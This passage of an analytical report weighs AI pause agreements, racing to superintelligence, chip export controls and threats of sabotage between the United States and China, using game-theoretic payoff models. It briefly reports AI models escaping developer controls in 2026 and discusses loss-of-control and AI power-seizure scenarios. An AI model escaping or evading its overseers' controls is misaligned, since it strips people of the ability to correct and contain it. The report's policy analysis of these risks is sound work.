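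The plan depends on including other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

They acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States its lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and the limits would hurt industry and financial markets. The agreement would also create some opportunities for authoritarian power, though they think fewer than the present course would. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is even more dangerous. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, but a government that put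 the chance at one in a thousand might not agree.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, though they saw no political will to do so. They warned that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that some of the time for doing so has already passed. An agreement that let companies keep using their present models would have to stop them from using those models for prohibited research.

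### Cheating, unequal limits and delay

Inspections can make an agreement with China work even if they miss some violations. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose it puts that chance at 50 per cent, and inspectors then find no violations. If the inspectors would catch a cheater 80 per cent of the time and never accuse an honest country, the chance that the rival is complying rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent, which is high enough for the country to hold back.

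In this example, inspections make restraint worthwhile if they would catch a cheater more than half the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would work only if a violation also brought a penalty, such as the other country resuming its own race before the cheater could gain much.

An agreement that stopped both countries where they are would also keep the United States ahead, and China might see it as a promise to remain second. China has long rejected talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but not arms-control talks. China would find a common ceiling, such as the one in the draft agreement, easier to accept because it could catch up to that level, but the United States would have to give up its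 lead. Shared benefits or a gradual schedule could make the exchange fairer, but no agreement could preserve the full American lead while letting China catch up.

Finally, either country could use talks to gain time. China could keep negotiating while its companies catch up, and the United States could point to the talks when critics demand stronger action. This would be a serious danger if one country slowed down while waiting for an agreement. Neither has yet promised to slow down, and Bessent insists that American companies must keep their lead, so the two countries give up almost nothing by continuing to talk. A country that did slow down could protect itself by taking small steps, each with an expiry date, and extending them only if inspections showed that the other country had done the same.

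## Racing to stay ahead

If China rejects limits on AI, or accepts them and cheats, the United States could instead try to make AI safe by building the most powerful systems first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to dominate all rivals.

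### The case for racing

As a safety strategy, racing rests on five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not the leading country does. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", or else deprives humanity of its benefits.
2. The leading country would handle such power more carefully than its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays from June 2024. He thought "the free world's very survival" depended on the race, and he trusted the American constitution to restrain the winner.
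3. The leader can keep its lead. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead.
4. The leader will spend part of its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment.
5. The winner can then protect everyone else. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

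Few people defend all five. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, but he also wants them to slow down. American policy documents mostly stress winning. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three arguments that supporters of racing often make. If AI can cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Alignment researchers need highly capable models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development also slows alignment research. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead today could become a huge one.

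The argument depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. But racing can be unsafe and still be the best choice, as long as it is better than letting a rival win.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which a rational government races despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of the system, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers the resulting Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so racing halves its chance of an outcome this bad.

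National interests can diverge from humanity's. Suppose a Chinese project would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control, twice that of a US project. If the United States held back, the chance that anyone would lose control of a superintelligence would be 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. If it went ahead, the chance would be 10 per cent. Racing would halve the danger as the US government sees it but more than double the danger to humanity.

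### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei uses "race to the top" for a different strategy, in which a company builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially, giving its competitors a reason to copy its precautions. Amodei stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The strategy is close to a cooperative one, because the leader accepts a disadvantage in the hope that rivals will accept it too. But it relies on competition for staff and customers, so it requires no agreement between companies.

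His main evidence comes from hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls "X". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the story because he doesn't name the practice, and a company can be interested in a precaution without adopting it.

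Amodei admits that although a company in the lead has more influence over its rivals, being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better precautions and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate". He also worries that some job candidates praise X only to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

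Both men accept that a company can set a good example from second place, though Amodei thinks the effect is weaker. This weakens the argument for being first. Suppose a leader's example cuts the industry's chance of disaster by 20 per cent, but the faster pace raises the remaining chance by 10 per cent, so the overall fall is 12 per cent. A company in second place would do more good if its example cut the chance by 15 per cent without speeding anyone up.

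ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls for a slowdown with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before.

### Is anyone else racing?

Critics of racing rarely claim that China will stop developing AI if the United States does. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts the race narrative but agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. It is harder to tell whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate others.

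Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no such race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many strong models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found no clear public sign in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, but a government could also hide a serious programme.

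If China is not racing, an American race could persuade it to start. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence therefore depends partly on what the United States does. If an agreement with inspections reduced that chance to 5 per cent, the United States would do better by holding back.

### Would the leader be careful?

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain democratic after winning the race. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this danger because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time for public oversight.

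Rendall and colleagues also question whether the current US government would use a victory in the AI race to improve safety. They write that the government has announced it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The worst known escapes of 2026 also happened at American companies, but those companies disclosed their incidents and others may not have, so this does not show that Chinese companies are more careful.

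### A lead is hard to keep and spend

Bauschard asks what leading in AI means, including which capabilities count, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage may therefore require a much longer lead than the few months that separate the best American and Chinese models by public measures.

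Rivals can also shorten a lead by training on the leader's outputs, sabotaging its data centres or stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by the most capable states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

A leader whose AI rapidly improved itself might still widen its lead. But the speed would leave less time to test each system, and a country that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

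The leader must also be willing to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer can safely handle AI up to a certain capability, and safety research raises that limit. If its next system would exceed the limit, the developer has to wait. Tests can reveal the danger, but they don't help if the developer feels unable to stop. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one.

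Supporters of racing can reply that those researchers will have better AI assistants. This is a serious point, since AI already does much of the technical work at leading companies. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing developers have reason to use those assistants to improve capabilities instead. AI can also do little to speed up some other work that safety requires, such as passing laws and negotiating with rivals.

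Developers' record of giving up a lead for safety is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

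Time that a country spends on safety also shortens its lead. If the country is seven months ahead but needs eight months to gain a decisive advantage, it has no time to spare for safety.

### What winning would leave unsolved

Aschenbrenner did not make clear how the winner would protect everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that his plan depends on China not attacking while the United States finishes building superintelligence. China would then have to accept an American safety regime, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable harm.

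Even a winner with perfectly aligned AI would still face dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to catastrophe: AI that seizes power, people who use obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. Alignment alone prevents only the first, and the other four could still appear long after the race was over.

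### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a game between two countries. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind, then change one payoff at a time. Each number is a country's payoff.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
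| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Even when a race is more dangerous, each country still gets more by racing whatever the other does, although the result is now worse for both. When winning becomes less valuable, a country gets a payoff of 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates, but it is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will show restraint would still race.

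Only the last change creates a stag hunt. Under the formula from the five-factor game, a country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The result depends on the claim that cooperation would make mutual restraint much more valuable, which is the least certain step because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not try to estimate how likely such cooperation is. They also warn against relying on the exact numbers, since only the order of the payoffs matters to their argument.

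They could instead have reached a stag hunt by lowering the payoff from racing alone further. They lower it to 3 partly because a country that loses control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. If that risk lowered the payoff to 2, mutual restraint could stay at 3, and a country should hold back if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. The greatest weakness of the case for racing may therefore be the assumption that the winner will control what it builds.

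### Why a decisive prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the same belief makes racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the leader might avoid an attack. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand what the leader was building, but then they would not be racing to build it either. The leader could keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off if they thought they could win, but if they had a good chance of winning, the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

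Spying creates a similar trap. If rivals can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

The belief in a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its makers too if they lost control of it. Rivals would keep up with gradual progress, so one country could probably gain a decisive lead only through a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

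Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, but their payoff table appears to contain an error. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to its racing rival, so a state should hold back whatever its rival does, which contradicts their text. Swapping the two numbers makes the game a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race is worth 1. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

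Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains has less reason to fear a war or a sudden loss of control, but also less reason to fear coming second. The argument is harder to apply to a rival that does not yet take superintelligence seriously but might in two years. The leader could then have a reason to finish before the rival notices, and their answer about unaware rivals does not cover this case.

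Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. That could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. War could also start by miscalculation. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win, and military AI could leave them less time to think in a crisis.

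They consider losing control the gravest risk, because it could harm everyone, including the winner. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Slowing down increases the risk of losing the race but reduces the other two risks, so the right choice depends on the relative size of the three.

### How alignment and time affect the choice

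That balance depends largely on how hard it is to align very powerful AI and how soon such AI will arrive, neither of which is known. There are three broad strategies. In cooperative development, several developers continue under shared rules and build defences against dangerous AI. In a race for strategic advantage, one country or alliance tries to get far ahead, perhaps by taking control of its companies. In a global moratorium, countries agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability. If all three are feasible and otherwise equally attractive, the best choice is roughly as follows.

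| Difficulty of alignment | Powerful AI in under 5 years | In 5 to 20 years | In more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Race, or a moratorium if it is only a year or two away | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Race or moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or possibly a race | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially in the first half of the period | Cooperative development |

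Cooperation takes time, because governments have to write rules and developers have to build defences. If powerful AI is close and alignment is easy, a careful leader could use its advantage to prevent misuse. Who wins the race makes no difference if alignment is very hard, because nobody could control the result. These are judgements, and they are least certain in the moderate cases.

The left-hand column matters most now because, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In that column, the choice between a race and a moratorium depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

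Even a small chance that alignment is very hard may be enough to favour slowing down. Suppose that chance is h. If alignment is easy, racing instead of slowing gains a country G. If it is very hard, racing leads to a catastrophe that costs D, which slowing would have prevented with probability a. Racing is then the better choice only if

h < G / (G + aD).

If the catastrophe is 20 times as bad as the gain is good, and slowing would certainly prevent it, a country should race only if h is below about 5 per cent. But if it slows alone, its rival may cause the same catastrophe. If slowing has only a one-in-four chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The objection to racing is therefore strongest when one country's slowing leads others to slow too.

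Roussel and colleagues examine how a rival's position affects a state's choice between pausing and racing. In their model, two states either pause or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As in some earlier race models, the states tend to race when they are nearly level or when the winner would gain a great advantage over the loser. If one state is well ahead and fears catastrophe, it may pause while a less worried rival races to overtake it. Both are more likely to pause when they are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

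### What would make racing the right choice

Each premise of the case for racing suggests something that people could look for.

| What matters | Observation that would favour racing | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's intentions | It keeps racing after a serious offer of limits with inspections | The United States and China have agreed to talk but not to limit AI |
| Alignment | Developers can predict how stronger models will behave, and escapes become rarer | OpenAI's models got past its controls in July and again in September |
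| The size of the lead | The leader can spend several months on safety and still protect others, and its models are safe from theft | Public estimates of the gap to the best downloadable models range from about three to seven months |
| The use of the lead | A binding rule makes the leader slow down at a stated level of danger | Companies have paused briefly, but no common limit binds them |
| The effects of winning | Courts and legislators can restrain the winner, and rivals would accept its protection | Aschenbrenner's plan left the means unclear |

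The most important evidence concerns how hard alignment is and what the rival intends. If alignment is very hard, winning does not help, whatever the rival does. If alignment is manageable but the rival would accept limits, a race adds danger for little benefit. The case for racing is strongest when developers can control very powerful AI and a less careful rival will build it regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will. They consider this certainty unrealistic, because deterrence or cooperation could still change the rival's mind.

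Switching from cooperation to racing is easier than switching back. If talks fail, a country can still start to race, although it may have lost some of its lead. Once it has started racing, its rivals have more reason to distrust any offer of restraint. This favours trying cooperation first while the evidence is unclear, unless AI is advancing so quickly that a delay of a few months would decide the outcome.

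## Denying rivals chips and threatening sabotage

A country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by moving faster itself. One way is denial, which means withholding chips, model access or knowledge from a rival. Another is to leave the rival its chips but threaten to harm it if it uses them in a certain way. The United States already uses denial against China, while threats against AI projects are still mostly theoretical.

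### How chip controls could buy time

Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best chips for frontier training. If Chinese developers get fewer of these chips, they must train smaller models or spend longer on training. The American lead then grows, and American developers could use the extra months for safety.

If a leader is three months ahead and slows to half speed, a rival at full speed catches up in six months, which gives the leader three months for safety work. If chip controls hold the rival to three-quarters speed, catching up takes twelve months and the leader gains six months for safety work. If they hold the rival to half speed, it never catches up.

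Denying rivals chips helps safety only if the leader slows down. If the leader continues at full speed, its lead grows but nobody has more time to test the next model. Export rules restrict chip sales abroad but do not require American developers to use the time for safety.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but has often changed its policy on chips just below that level. It halted exports of these chips in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later arranged sales of a stronger chip, the H200. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*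 (2026).

In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter it reported on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of the older H100, that would be some 77,000 chips. Running together at the speed assumed for inspections, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days.

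Those sales have now stopped. Chinese companies often get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other states must now identify their end users (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with pending sales have 90 days to get them (CyberScoop, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China. It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

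Congress may tighten export controls further. The House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access. The Associated Press describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review chip licences, ask the Commerce Department to track chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have asked for records of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip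 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The evidence on whether chip export controls have slowed China is indirect, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have advanced without them. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. Public estimates in late 2026 ranged from about three to seven months. The gap has not visibly widened, but the controls may have kept China from closing it.

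Chinese developers have also managed with less. DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for frontier models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. A shortage of chips may have encouraged DeepSeek to become more efficient, but it might have done so anyway.

China's own policy makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that in August 2026 the Chinese government was approving H200 imports case by case while domestic chips took over the market. For part of the year, then, China was turning away chips that the US government was willing to let it buy. The controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but the public record does not show that they have given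 American developers much extra time.

### The distillation dispute

A developer short of chips can still learn from a stronger model by training on its outputs, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

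China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also offered to discuss AI risks on equal terms.

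Both governments are partly right. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms place restrictions on using their models to build competitors.

Preventing distillation would not necessarily give the leader more time for safety, because rivals that copy the leader slow down when it does. If the leader is three months ahead and its followers slow half as much as it does, it can gain six months for safety before they catch up. If ending distillation stretched the lead to four months but made the followers more independent, so that they slowed only a quarter as much as the leader, the leader would gain a little over five months.

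### Obstacle or bargaining chip

Export controls on chips can make an agreement harder to reach. If China believes that the United States wants a monopoly, it may see an offer of shared limits as another way to keep it in second place. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which could make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could more easily count the world's chips if a few accessible factories still made nearly all of them.

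On the other hand, the United States needs something to offer in return for restraint, and controls let it offer access to chips in monitored data centres. Controls may also reduce the benefits a rival needs to accept a deal. In the earlier bargain between a leader and a laggard, the laggard had a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leader and needed benefits worth 10 to stop racing. If controls cut that chance to 10 per cent, it would need no benefits. But if they also convinced the laggard that winning mattered three times as much, it would need benefits worth 20.

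So far Washington has not used chips to bargain for safety. It allowed H200 sales to China in return for a tariff, and it left chip controls out of its September talks with China on AI incidents. The distillation dispute came just before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), but the two presidents still agreed to a dialogue later that month. That agreement contained no limits, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept limits while the chip controls remain.

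A bargain would also require China to trust an American promise to keep supplying chips, which it has little reason to do after several reversals since April 2025. A law that let Congress review licences might make such a promise harder to give but more believable once Congress had approved it. The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known strategy based on threats is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. MAIM is one part of a wider plan that also includes staying competitive and keeping advanced chips from spreading.

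*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. The rivals have reason to do this because they would be in danger if the state lost control of the system, and at the state's mercy if it kept control. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

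The response would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss their red lines in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

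### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list several important differences between the two.

| | Nuclear deterrence | AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for superintelligence |
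| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| How visible the provocation is | Very | Rivals may disagree about whether it has happened |
| What the response achieves | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Whether the weapon could act by itself | No | Possibly |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains mathematically why retaliation matters. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of succeeding, I the cost of the attempt and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. A first strike is worthwhile only if

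V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50 per cent, V must exceed 1,020. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to reduce π to 10 per cent, V must exceed 9,100. The paper argues that no similar threat of retaliation restrains an AI race, because a state that has lost to a superintelligence cannot strike back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are applying the wrong test. Their strategy is to prevent a project from succeeding, which does not depend on retaliation or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States do.

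### Would the threat work?

A state can stop a rival's attempt to build superintelligence only if it notices the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or wrongly conclude that chips meant for a national cloud service are part of a race to superintelligence.

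False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid, and that spies raise the alarm over 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would then be correct. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. That is true, but a state with no policy of sabotage would be less likely to act on false alarms.

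It is also unclear how much progress toward superintelligence should trigger an attack. MIRI, whose researchers drafted the agreement to prevent superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's contribution to research grows gradually. A state could approach a full recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, and rivals might have little time to respond once it arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals, for example, have indicated that a cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without specifying the threshold.

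That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while a recursion would happen inside a company. Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same internal evidence but disagreed in 2026 about how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold for faster research, and a foreign spy agency would know less than either.

Sabotage might not do lasting damage. MIRI argues that developers could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and that attacks would probably miss much of the hardware. In simulation games that the MIRI author joined, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. If the worst outcome is losing the project, a determined state may as well try, because it would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily.

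Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the strategy can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This makes sabotage seem more like chip controls, which delay a project but help only if someone uses the extra time well.

The most serious danger of threatening sabotage is that it could start a war. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. A state that expected an attack might strike first, or rush to finish its AI project before the attack came. Rendall and colleagues add that many of the world's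 advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an AI race would make a crisis over the island more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe superintelligence would create these tensions anyway, and that known steps and agreed red lines would make them easier to manage. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden jump that could leave one country dominant. Mazarr expects uneven progress through many small advances, so no single moment would justify an attack, and he sees no sign that either government currently disagrees.

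Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want AI projects to stay vulnerable. If one country followed their advice and the other followed Mazarr's, the first might mistake the other's defences for preparations to race.

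### When a penalty supports an agreement

Coercion and cooperation can be used together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that carefully designed deterrence could help discourage it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states will agree to halt development only if they can detect violations and stop them. MIRI finds this circular because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening punishment, but they need inspections to detect the violations they would punish. Rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing on inspections first and adding penalties later.

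The payoffs below start from the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, but the penalties and their effects are invented. If a country that races alone has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and being caught lowers its payoff by 3, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.5.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
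|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Credible penalty for racing | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| The same penalty, with frequent false accusations | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| A penalty that looks like a bid for dominance | 2 | 2.5 | −1 | 2 |

The credible penalty turns the game into a stag hunt. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that its rival will too. With better detection, it needs less confidence in its rival. If the chance of being caught rises to 80 per cent, the payoff from racing alone falls to 1.6 and the threshold for holding back falls to about 59 per cent.

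False accusations can undo this. In the third row, a country that holds back still has a 20 per cent chance of suffering the penalty by mistake, which makes racing slightly better again. If d is the chance of catching a racer, f the chance of punishing an innocent country and F the size of the penalty, restraint is the better reply to restraint only if

(d − f)F > 1.

A larger penalty therefore helps only if inspectors can tell the guilty from the innocent. If they cannot, making it harsher achieves nothing.

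In the last row, the country suspects that its rival will use the penalty to keep it weak whether or not it races. The punishment for racing is the same as in the second row, but restraint is worth less to the country because it expects to remain at its rival's mercy. Racing therefore becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

A penalty is more likely to support an agreement if it applies equally to both countries, follows a specific violation and ends when the violation ends. American chip controls do not meet these conditions, because they apply to China whether it races or holds back. They would discourage racing if the United States said which limits and inspections China would have to accept to regain access to chips, and accepted the same ones itself.

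## Compelling developers by law, lawsuits and refusal

A government can give orders to companies in its own country, whereas it can only bargain with foreign rivals or threaten them. It can also invite domestic companies to cooperate, and in June 2026 the US government tried both orders and invitations within ten days. Developers, employees and campaigners can apply pressure too, often by refusing to supply something that others want.

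### From a voluntary framework to an order

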